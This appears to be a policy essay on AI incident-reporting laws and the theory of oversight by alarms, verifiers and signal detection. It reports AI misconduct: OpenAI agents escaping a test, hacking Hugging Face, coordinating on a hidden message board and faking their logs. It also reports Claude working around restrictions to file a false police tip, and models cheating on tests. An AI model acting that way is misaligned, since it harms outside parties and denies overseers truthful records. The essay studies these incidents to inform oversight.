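The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under both, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is much lower than California's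 for catastrophic risk, because one serious injury is enough.

| Rules | Deadline for the developer | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
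| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | Postponed in practice |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states later agreed on December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay affects the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so the duty to report applies to almost nothing until those dates.

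The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies what "undue delay" means. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody has been hurt.

California has no official figures yet on how well its system works. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

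### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the country's first law on reporting such incidents. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

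Arnold and Llerena explain why. Three of the four branches require kinds of harm that nobody suffered here. The fourth covers deception, and the attack had to meet all of its conditions. The models had bypassed their restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, and probably not to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests may not have applied. Mission Local describes the law as excluding every incident during an evaluation, which is broader than the exception in the text. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, since it caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

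New evidence on deception came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to conduct. Mission Local writes that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. This evidence might not have changed the state's answer, because it would still have been unclear whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. But the state had answered weeks before the report came out. Arnold and Llerena mainly object to this order of events, because a report is supposed to produce the information, but the law requires a company to report only once it already has it.

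Under this proposal, the duty to report an event would depend on how much it could teach the government about risk. Companies would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposed failures of safety or security. The duty would also cover models used only internally, and an agency could adjust the list of events by regulation as some kinds became familiar. To keep costs down, a company would file a simple notice at first and a fuller report once it had dealt with the problem. Less urgent matters would go into periodic reports.

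This seems right about the threshold, given how little the current reports contain. Under three of the four branches, the state gets a date and a paragraph only after someone has been hurt or property badly damaged, and it would hear about the worst of these events anyway. The wording is harder to get right. "Unexpected" is a vague trigger when a large developer's models surprise its staff every week, and companies could either flood the agency with reports or decide that very little counts as unexpected. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if the duty depends on a company doing a risk assessment, and nobody sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to do fewer or worse ones.

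*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026), a study of governments' own use of AI, notes that standardised complaint procedures make it easier for outsiders to show that something went wrong. Peterson also warns that insiders can learn from fixed criteria exactly what will pass review. His concern is with future governments, but it also applies to companies. A developer that knows the four branches of the definition well can learn which incidents it never has to report.

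Enforcing even the parts of SB 53 that do apply depends on someone raising an alarm. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep to their published frameworks. The group expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) view the law more favourably, as a first step towards gathering evidence for better policy. They agree that California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

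California has started to respond. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At the start of December he was planning a further order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). But the legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, because a governor's order can't.

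The federal government could also override state laws. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. California and New York have also prepared for a milder outcome, in which their officials accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, though Congress has not passed such a standard.

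### From a false police tip to a public report

A smaller incident shows how a warning can go unraised. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not learn its source for about two months.

On 9 October Anthropic made the incident public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with others in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude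 AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police were the only outsiders who could have noticed, and they had only another false tip on a public form. Hugging Face could recognise a break-in, but a false tip from an AI model looks like one from a person, so even a well-run police department could have read it carefully and raised no alarm. Anthropic had records showing what had happened, but someone had to go through them first.

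Anthropic's disclosure seems to have been voluntary, at least as far as the reporting laws are concerned. SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, because nobody died or was injured and one false tip is very far from a catastrophic risk. New York's law uses the same definition and was not yet in force. The EU's rules require a report only for serious harm, and the incident fell well short of that.

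A wider definition would have fixed only part of the problem. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes weeks to notice one can still report on time. A law could shorten that deadline, but to make companies discover incidents sooner, it would have to require them to monitor their models more closely, which would be prior regulation.

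The false tip did little damage, and the whole system shouldn't be judged by it. It matters mainly because the same gap in detection could let something worse go unnoticed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in July that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In those cases too, the people affected had to rely on the developer to tell them whose model it was.

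### Evaluators inside the companies

Six days after disclosing the false tip, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

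These arrangements are closer to a patrol than to a fire alarm. An embedded evaluator can read a developer's internal records and test its unreleased models before anyone has complained. Evaluators are therefore well suited to finding dangers that others miss, such as a model that behaves badly only in internal use. If they publish their findings, they can also raise the alarm for everyone else, as the inspector general's audits did in the veterans' hospital scandal.

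But Congress patrols agencies that it created and can punish. METR is a private organisation that works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's agreement. Bank examiners work for the government, and banks can't refuse them entry, so Anthropic's comparison is too favourable to Anthropic. An evaluator may also worry that a company it embarrasses won't invite it back, and SB 53 doesn't protect it against that.

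In September, Newsom signed two AI auditing laws that take California a step towards a more official kind of patrol (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an outside auditor.

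For now, embedded evaluators can tell the public only what their agreement with each company allows. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

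The scope of an outside investigation can matter more than the redactions in its report. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail but say little about what OpenAI knew or when. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the report good but said it barely discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

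Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind a warning. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, since a warning about dangerously fast progress shouldn't help others achieve it, but the redactions leave legislators with little of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

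## When a legislator can believe a warning

A legislator who hears a warning about AI often can't check it herself, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows, so she has to judge it partly by who gave it and what they stand to gain. The 1984 argument left this problem open. Ten years later, Lupia and McCubbins argued that an alarm helps a legislator only if she can learn from it. If she can't tell true reports from false ones, and patrols cost too much, then delegating to an agency amounts to abdication.

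Earlier scholars had mostly assumed either that legislators could overcome this problem or that they couldn't. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) set out to derive the conditions under which they can. In Lupia and McCubbins's view, lying takes an opportunity and a motive. Anyone who makes a report has the opportunity, so a legislator needs to find sentinels with no motive to lie, or remove the motive from those who have one.

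### A game with a status quo and a proposal

Lupia and McCubbins represent policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. Each player has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. Everyone knows where the existing policy, the status quo, lies. An agency has proposed to replace it, and the sentinel knows where the proposal lies but the principal doesn't. The game has five steps:

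1. Chance and earlier events fix the status quo, the proposal, the ideal points and the costs.
2. The sentinel tells the principal that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for her than the status quo. It may lie.
3. A verifier reveals the proposal's true position with probability v, and otherwise reveals nothing.
4. The principal decides whether to pay to investigate the proposal herself, which is the model's version of a police patrol.
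5. She accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

A lying sentinel incurs a penalty, t, only if the verifier reveals the truth, which happens with probability v. The expected penalty is therefore t × v. A penalty of 0.2 with an even chance of exposure deters as much as a penalty of 1 with a one-in-ten chance, because both come to 0.1. If nobody can verify the message, v is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, however large t is.

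In practice, a liar may also get caught and go unpunished. Lupia and McCubbins think penalties can work without being large or certain, but they expect catching the liar to be the hard part.

### What lets the principal learn

In the model, four conditions can help the principal learn from the sentinel: a penalty for lying, costly action that the principal can observe, similar preferences, and a chance of verification. If all four are missing, the principal learns nothing. Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient.

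A penalty for lying lets the principal rule out some lies, but not all. In an example from Lupia and McCubbins, a sentinel receives $11 if the principal rejects a proposal, $19 if she accepts proposal X, and $24 if she accepts proposal Y. Lying costs the sentinel $10. Recommending a harmful X would gain the sentinel only $8, which is less than the penalty, while recommending a harmful Y would gain $13. So when the sentinel tells the principal that a proposal is "better", she can rule out a harmful X but not a harmful Y.

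People show how much they want something by what they give up to get it. If an agency has to spend $100 to make a proposal and still makes it, the change must be worth at least $100 to the agency, so the legislator knows that it isn't trivial. The Administrative Procedure Act has this effect because the steps it requires use up an agency's time and budget. But she can't tell from the expense whether the change would be good for her.

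A legislator can believe a sentinel's message if she is certain that they want the same outcome, because the sentinel then has no reason to mislead her. If she is certain that they want different outcomes, and lying has no consequences for the sentinel, she should ignore the message, even though it may be true. If she is unsure, she should give the message more weight the more likely they are to agree. She can look for sentinels who share her views, but relying on that alone is risky because she may misjudge them.

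Verification helps because the verifier sometimes tells the principal the truth and because the risk of exposure discourages the sentinel from lying. The model takes v as given, but a real legislature has to find or create a verifier. It can listen to informed groups that want opposite outcomes, since each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. It can also set up an office for the purpose, as Congress did in 1921 when it created the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) to audit agencies. Competition among lobbyists also penalizes lying, because a group that misleads a busy legislator may not get another meeting.

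### How the principal is fooled

Lupia and McCubbins work through an example in the appendix to their paper. The principal's ideal point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2, and the agency's ideal point is 0.1. (One sentence mislabels 0.1 as the principal's ideal point, but the calculations show it is the agency's.) The principal prefers any proposal between 0.2 and 0.8 to the status quo. At first she thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

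Each player's payoff is minus the distance between the final policy and that player's ideal point. The status quo gives the principal −0.3. A proposal that could be anywhere is on average 0.25 from her ideal point, so she expects −0.25 if she accepts it, and she does. But the agency has proposed its own ideal point, 0.1, and she ends up with −0.4.

Now suppose making a proposal lowers the agency's utility by 0.05. Moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 0.1, so the agency goes ahead. The principal can rule out proposals within 0.05 of the status quo, because no agency would gain enough from them to offset the loss. That barely improves her estimate, to about −0.24, and she accepts again. A loss of 0.1 would have protected her by cancelling the agency's gain, but it would also have discouraged an agency that wanted to make a small improvement.

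The next sentinel also has an ideal point of 0.1 and faces no penalty for lying. The principal thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sentinel's ideal point is 0.5, like hers, and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.1. Even a sentinel at 0.1 would agree with her about proposals above 0.8, which both like less than the status quo. These make up about 22 percent of the positions she still thinks possible. She therefore puts the chance that they agree at 80 percent plus 22 percent of the remaining 20 percent, or 84.4 percent.

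The sentinel lies and says "better". It gains 0.1, because policy moves from 0.2 to exactly where it wants. The principal now expects −0.167 from accepting, well above the −0.3 she gets from the status quo, so she accepts and ends up with −0.4. Her reasoning was sound, because most sentinels she might have met would have told her the truth.

An expected penalty of 0.1 removes the motive to lie because it equals the gain from lying, and in the model a sentinel lies only if it comes out ahead. The sentinel would say "worse", and the principal would reject the proposal and stay at −0.3.

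| Set-up | What the principal does | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No sentinel, proposing is free | Accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| No sentinel, proposing costs 0.05 | Accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sentinel at 0.1, no penalty for lying | Hears "better", accepts 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sentinel at 0.1, expected penalty of 0.1 | Hears "worse", keeps the status quo | −0.3 |

The lie leaves her no worse off than if she had no sentinel, since she would have accepted the proposal anyway. But it makes her less likely to investigate the proposal herself. In the example, investigating is worth about 0.04 to her before she hears the message and only about 0.01 afterwards.

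The sentinel's lie is a false reassurance. The same penalty would not deter every false warning. If the agency had proposed 0.5, the principal's favourite policy, this sentinel would have gained 0.3 by calling the proposal "worse" and keeping the status quo. Deterring that lie would require an expected penalty three times as large.

Bawn doubts that the uncertainty in such examples is typical of regulation. The groups that regulation affects usually hold more extreme views than Congress, which has to balance them, and Congress knows which way they lean. It is more likely to know what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants than what current air-quality rules achieve. A group with a well-known position can't pretend to be an ally, but a legislator can predict what it will say, so she learns little from hearing it.

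### When only one side complains

Students complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but not when the marks are too high. Cameron and Gordon use this comparison to explain the economist Canice Prendergast's work on officials who grant benefits or enforce the law. An immigrant who gets a green card by mistake doesn't report the error, and neither does a guilty suspect whom the police let go. Even if every complaint is true, the overseer hears only about mistakes that hurt the person complaining.

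Officials can then stay out of trouble by giving people what they want. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) shows that an agency facing this problem may do best to ignore some legitimate complaints. It may also monitor officials where there seems to be no need, take longer over decisions, and bias its oversight against the people who complain. These practices are a sensible response to one-sided information here, though they look like the faults of a bad bureaucracy. The earlier *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast 2002) found that feedback from clients helps when they want what the principal wants but can do harm otherwise, which is close to the condition of similar preferences.

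Prendergast looked for the effect in the Los Angeles Police Department, which began investigating every complaint against its officers in 1998, after previously investigating between 50 and 70 percent. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and the department fired 55 officers in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year before. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast describes a strategy of "drive and wave", in which officers drove past suspects they would once have confronted. The homicide rate rose to a level last seen in the mid-1990s.

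The timing fits his theory, but the reform followed a scandal over the conduct of anti-gang officers, which could have changed policing by itself. Shootings involving officers also fell by 45 percent in 1998, which may have been part of the reform's aim. The case is stronger evidence that officers respond to complaints than it is that the city was worse off overall.

Regulators face a similar imbalance. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) shows that lopsided outside information leads to lopsided political control, which makes regulation biased and inconsistent. Their related working paper, *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (1996), finds the same faults when the signals are too coarse and the oversight tools too simple for what the agency regulates.

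In drug approval, for example, patients can complain if an approved drug injures them, but those whom a rejected drug would have helped seldom know it. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions outsiders judge after the fact, and finds that she restricts or delays approvals even when she isn't waiting for new information. An AI regulator that relied on complaints could become too cautious in the same way. It could also be too lax about dangers whose victims can't tell that AI was responsible, because nobody would complain about them.

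### Honest sentinels who warn too often

A sentinel can also weaken its own warnings without lying. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014), Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec study a lower court that may depart from what a higher court wants. A judge who disagrees with the ruling can dissent, though dissenting has some downside for her. The higher court sees the ruling and the dissent but not the facts, and decides whether to review the case. A review takes time but always reveals the facts, so a false alarm would achieve nothing and the dissenter never raises one.

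The effect of a judge's dissent depends on how often she dissents. Suppose that cases lie on a line, that the lower court defies the higher court in those between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the severity of a violation is its distance below 0.8. If the judge dissents only in cases between 0.4 and 0.5, the violations she reports have an average severity of 0.35. If she dissents in every case between 0.4 and 0.7, the average falls to 0.25. The higher court reviews a case when the severity it expects exceeds the burden of review. If that burden is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a dissent leads to a review drops from 35 to 25 percent.

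The lower court then has less to fear and defies the higher court more often. So beyond a certain point, more true warnings lead to worse behaviour. A judge who would hardly ever dissent has no effect. Compliance is highest between these extremes, when the lower court obeys just enough to avoid a dissent and nobody raises an alarm. This is another reason, besides the one Weingast and Moran gave for rare hearings, why a quiet system may be working well.

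Beim and colleagues also find that even a dissenter who shares the higher court's preferences exactly, and takes its costs into account, will dissent too often. The lower court has already ruled when she decides, so she considers only the case in front of her and not how her readiness to dissent affects what the lower court is willing to do. The higher court would do better with a sentinel slightly more tolerant than itself. In the Lupia and McCubbins model, by contrast, closer preferences never make the principal less likely to choose correctly. The results differ because their agency has made its proposal before the game starts, so it can't respond to how readily the sentinel warns.

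Judges seem to know about the problem. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, warned in 1990 of the "danger of crying wolf too often". A judge who sits on many cases can build a reputation for dissenting only when it matters. The model covers a single case, so it leaves out this effect.

There is some evidence that the higher court's response depends on what it already suspects. LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely* (2015) describes a test using American appeals courts, where a full court can rehear a case decided by a small panel of its judges. A dissent of the kind the theory counts as whistleblowing raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the panel and the full court were far apart ideologically, but by only about three points when they were close. This supports the idea that courts weigh alarms by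 their likely meaning, but the study doesn't test whether too many dissents reduce compliance.

### Why warnings have to be cheap to check

A higher court can review a case and settle whether a dissenter was right. Voters rarely have a similar way to check warnings about politicians, and Cameron and Gordon ask what happens when voters hear them. They distinguish between warnings from a neutral source, a challenger who wants the politician's job, and an interested party that wants a particular policy regardless of the facts.

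If voters can't check the warning, only the neutral source can inform them. A challenger would always accuse the incumbent of incompetence, and an association of civil engineers would always say that the country's bridges are falling apart, because its members build bridges. Voters learn nothing from a message they would have heard anyway. But if the evidence is easy to check, they can learn from biased sources too. They can even learn from silence, since an interested party that has bad news will want to share it.

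Cameron and Gordon require evidence that voters can check with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake and voters cannot tell whether it is. The same applies to legislators. If checking an alarm takes as much work as a patrol, legislators learn where to look but save little effort.

Hard evidence has a drawback if some mistakes are easier to prove than others. Suppose a politician's judgement is right 60 percent of the time, and it tells her to act. Acting then has a 40 percent chance of being a mistake, while doing nothing has a 60 percent chance. But if a challenger is watching, and a mistaken action is more than 1.5 times as likely to produce proof as a mistaken failure to act, she will protect herself by doing nothing. In general, she will do this when the ratio of those two likelihoods of proof exceeds q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that her judgement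 is right.

Cameron and Gordon think this helps explain why American criminal justice policy kept getting harsher between 1990 and 2010 while crime was falling. A crime by someone released early made headlines, whereas the harm done by long sentences and aggressive policing was hard to show. Phone cameras later supplied evidence of police violence, and the political incentives began to shift. Cameron and Gordon acknowledge that there were other causes.

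One remedy is to let the incumbent answer a challenger's accusations. The challenger will publish all the bad news and the incumbent all the good news, so voters see whatever evidence either of them has. This works less well when the accuser is a party with a stake in policy, because a politician who adopts the policy it wants can count on it to keep quiet about her mistakes.

### The four conditions applied to AI

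The research above concerns agencies, courts and elections. The analysis below applies the four conditions to AI, with the legislator as principal.

A developer resembles the sentinel at 0.1. It agrees with the legislator about extreme cases, since a catastrophe would be bad for business too. It may disagree about intermediate cases, where a release could be profitable for the company but too risky for the public. Its bad news is therefore more believable than its good news. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But a company that wants to release a model will call it safe whether or not it is, just as the sentinel said "better".

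A developer can benefit from warning that its models are dangerously capable, because the warning also advertises them and may build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. It helps a legislator judge the developer's motives if the developer also gives something up. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access after the false police tip is more persuasive than an expression of concern, though it doesn't show that the company had found every such incident.

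The legal penalties look small next to what is at stake. If a large developer gains more from silence than California's maximum fine of $1 million, the fine alone won't deter it, even if v is 1. Losing trust might deter it, but only if someone finds out that it stayed silent.

Of the people who might warn a legislator, employees often give up the most to do so. Someone who resigns or gives up equity to speak freely probably believes what she is saying, though she may be mistaken. Whistleblower protection reduces this sacrifice, so more people speak up, but their doing so is weaker evidence of how strongly they believe the warning. Rewards raise a similar problem. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of law and research in Europe and the United States, Bigus and Momsen (2023) report that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may also have unwanted side effects.

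Whistleblower protection still seems worth having for AI, because an employee who can point to records of internal tests doesn't need to ruin herself to be credible. Her preferences are harder to judge. A safety researcher may worry about smaller risks than the legislator does, and if she reports all of them, the legislator will give less weight to the serious warnings.

A rival firm resembles Cameron and Gordon's challenger. It gains if a competitor looks reckless, so a legislator has little reason to believe its accusation without evidence. If others can repeat the firm's test on the competitor's public model, the firm's motive hardly matters. The accused company will want to publish whatever helps its case, and the legislator can learn from both sides. A false accusation also invites an expensive reply, since the competitor knows its own product and can afford lawyers.

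But AI companies, unlike candidates for a single office, have a common interest in keeping quiet about faults that all their models share, such as the cheating on tests that METR found. A rival is therefore more useful as a source on one company's carelessness than on dangers that affect the whole industry.

Bawn's point applies to an advocacy group, because the legislator usually knows where it stands. A group that wants AI development to stop will warn about the next model whatever it is like. She would learn more if the same group said that a particular model was safe. Still, the group has a reputation to protect, especially if it expects to lobby for years, and a lawsuit costs more than a press release. Industry groups will dispute what it says, but hearing from opponents helps the legislator most when both sides are well informed. Here the companies have the logs, while the advocacy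 group mostly relies on what others publish.

In all these cases the legislator's best hope is to raise v, which also makes any penalty for lying more effective. Embedded evaluators such as METR could act as verifiers, since they have no model of their own to sell, but they need the company's permission. A public office with legal powers, like the auditor Congress created for federal agencies, would not need that permission. It could read the evidence behind a redacted warning and tell legislators whether it supports the warning, without publishing details that would help competitors.

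## False alarms and missed hazards

A good verifier can expose a sentinel who lies or exaggerates, but honest sentinels also make mistakes. Some raise false alarms about a danger that doesn't exist or is too small to justify a response. Others miss a real hazard until it is too late. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. An engineer who reports every odd test result will miss very little but waste a lot of her colleagues' time. If she waits for proof, she will waste less of their time but miss more hazards.

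Signal detection theory accounts for both false alarms and missed hazards. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise, and doctors now use the same ideas to judge screening tests.

### How often a warning is right

The chance that a warning is right depends on three numbers. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

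Suppose that evaluators test 10,000 AI systems, of which 1 percent are dangerous, and that their test has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous systems and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 warnings are right, or about 15 percent. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that a warning is right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

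Safe systems so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false warnings than correct ones. The share of warnings that are correct is therefore much lower than most people expect from a test that catches nine in ten dangerous systems. If 10 percent of the systems were dangerous, two-thirds of the same test's warnings would be correct.

The base rate was far lower in Anthropic's search of its logs for incidents on the open internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, just under 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found four incidents in which a model had broken into someone else's system. Nearly all the flags were therefore false alarms.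 This mattered little because a second look at each transcript took little effort, but the same false-alarm rate would be unworkable if every flag went to a legislator.

### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

It can make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong if missing a real danger would be much worse than responding to a false one. Let p be the probability of danger once the legislator has heard the warning. C(false alarm) is the cost of acting when there is no danger, and C(miss) is the cost of doing nothing when there is. If she acts, she expects to lose (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If she doesn't, she expects to lose p × C(miss). Acting is better when the second loss is larger, which happens when:

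p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The warning in the example is right 15 percent of the time, so she should act on it. Without a warning, she would have only the base rate of 1 percent, so she should leave the system alone.

The table shows the total losses across all 10,000 systems, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20. It includes a stricter test, with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

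| Policy | Needless responses | Missed dangers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Act on every system | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Act on warnings from the original test | 495 | 10 | 695 |
| Act on warnings from the stricter test | 99 | 40 | 899 |

Warnings from the stricter test are right 38 percent of the time, so it would have the better reputation, but it does more harm overall because it misses four times as many dangers. It would be the better choice only if a miss were less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. How often a sentinel's warnings are right is therefore a poor guide to her value unless we also know how many dangers she missed.

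The rule also explains how honest people can disagree about the same evidence. The developer loses the most when a safe model is delayed, while the public suffers much of the harm from a dangerous one. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of that harm, a miss is twice as bad for it as a false alarm. Its threshold for acting is then 33 percent, so it would sincerely decide to ignore some warnings that the legislator should act on.

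The simple rule assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share e, the threshold becomes C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + e × C(miss)). In the example, a response that prevents a quarter of the harm raises the threshold from 4.8 to 16.7 percent, just above the 15 percent chance that the warning is right. The legislator would then do better to ignore the warning or look for a more effective response.

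She can also test again before doing anything drastic. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the system, the probability of danger rises from 15 to 77 percent. But that holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two evaluators who read the same company report may both repeat its errors, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The harms from false alarms and misses are the hardest values to estimate for AI. A false alarm does harm partly by making people less attentive to the next warning, as with the judge who dissents too often. Where a miss could do irreversible harm, a very large C(miss) can push the threshold close to zero, so that almost any warning would justify almost any response.

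### How often regulators act on false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say that governments often act against risks that turn out to be minor or imaginary. The European Environment Agency looked into this claim after publishing a collection of case studies in 2001, all about real dangers that governments had failed to act on despite early warnings. The collection's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on false alarms and received no suitable ones.

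In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist.

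Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the regulation of saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. About a third turned out to be real risks. Acid rain was one of these. Two of the books that supplied cases had claimed that it did little or no harm in America, but a federal research programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third the science was still unsettled, as with the long-term effects of mobile phones. The remaining cases included alarms that had never led to regulation and measures that had traded one risk for another.

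Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their study shows that many popular examples of over-regulation are wrong, but it can't show how often warnings are false, because its 88 cases were a list of complaints about regulation, not a sample of all warnings.

The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, because scientists seldom prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A pointless rule can therefore stay in the unsettled category indefinitely. Kreps's complaint that the EU's AI Act was premature would also count as unsettled, since nobody has high confidence that the dangers it addresses are absent.

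Alarms that no government acted on don't count either, although they can do harm. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism never led to a ban, but it led many parents to refuse the vaccine, and measles came back in places where it had nearly disappeared.

When governments did act on a false alarm, the costs were mainly economic. But in 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived, and the programme killed some people and diverted resources from other health risks.

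A regulator who rarely acts on a false alarm is probably waiting for too much proof, if misses are as much worse than false alarms as the worked example assumes. In that example, a legislator who follows the rule responds to 495 false alarms to catch 90 real dangers.

### Harms that nobody reports

Missed hazards are harder to count than false alarms because there is no warning to check. Drug safety is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how often hazards go unreported. Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects once a drug is on sale, and researchers can compare those reports with the side effects found by studying the same patients more closely. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent.

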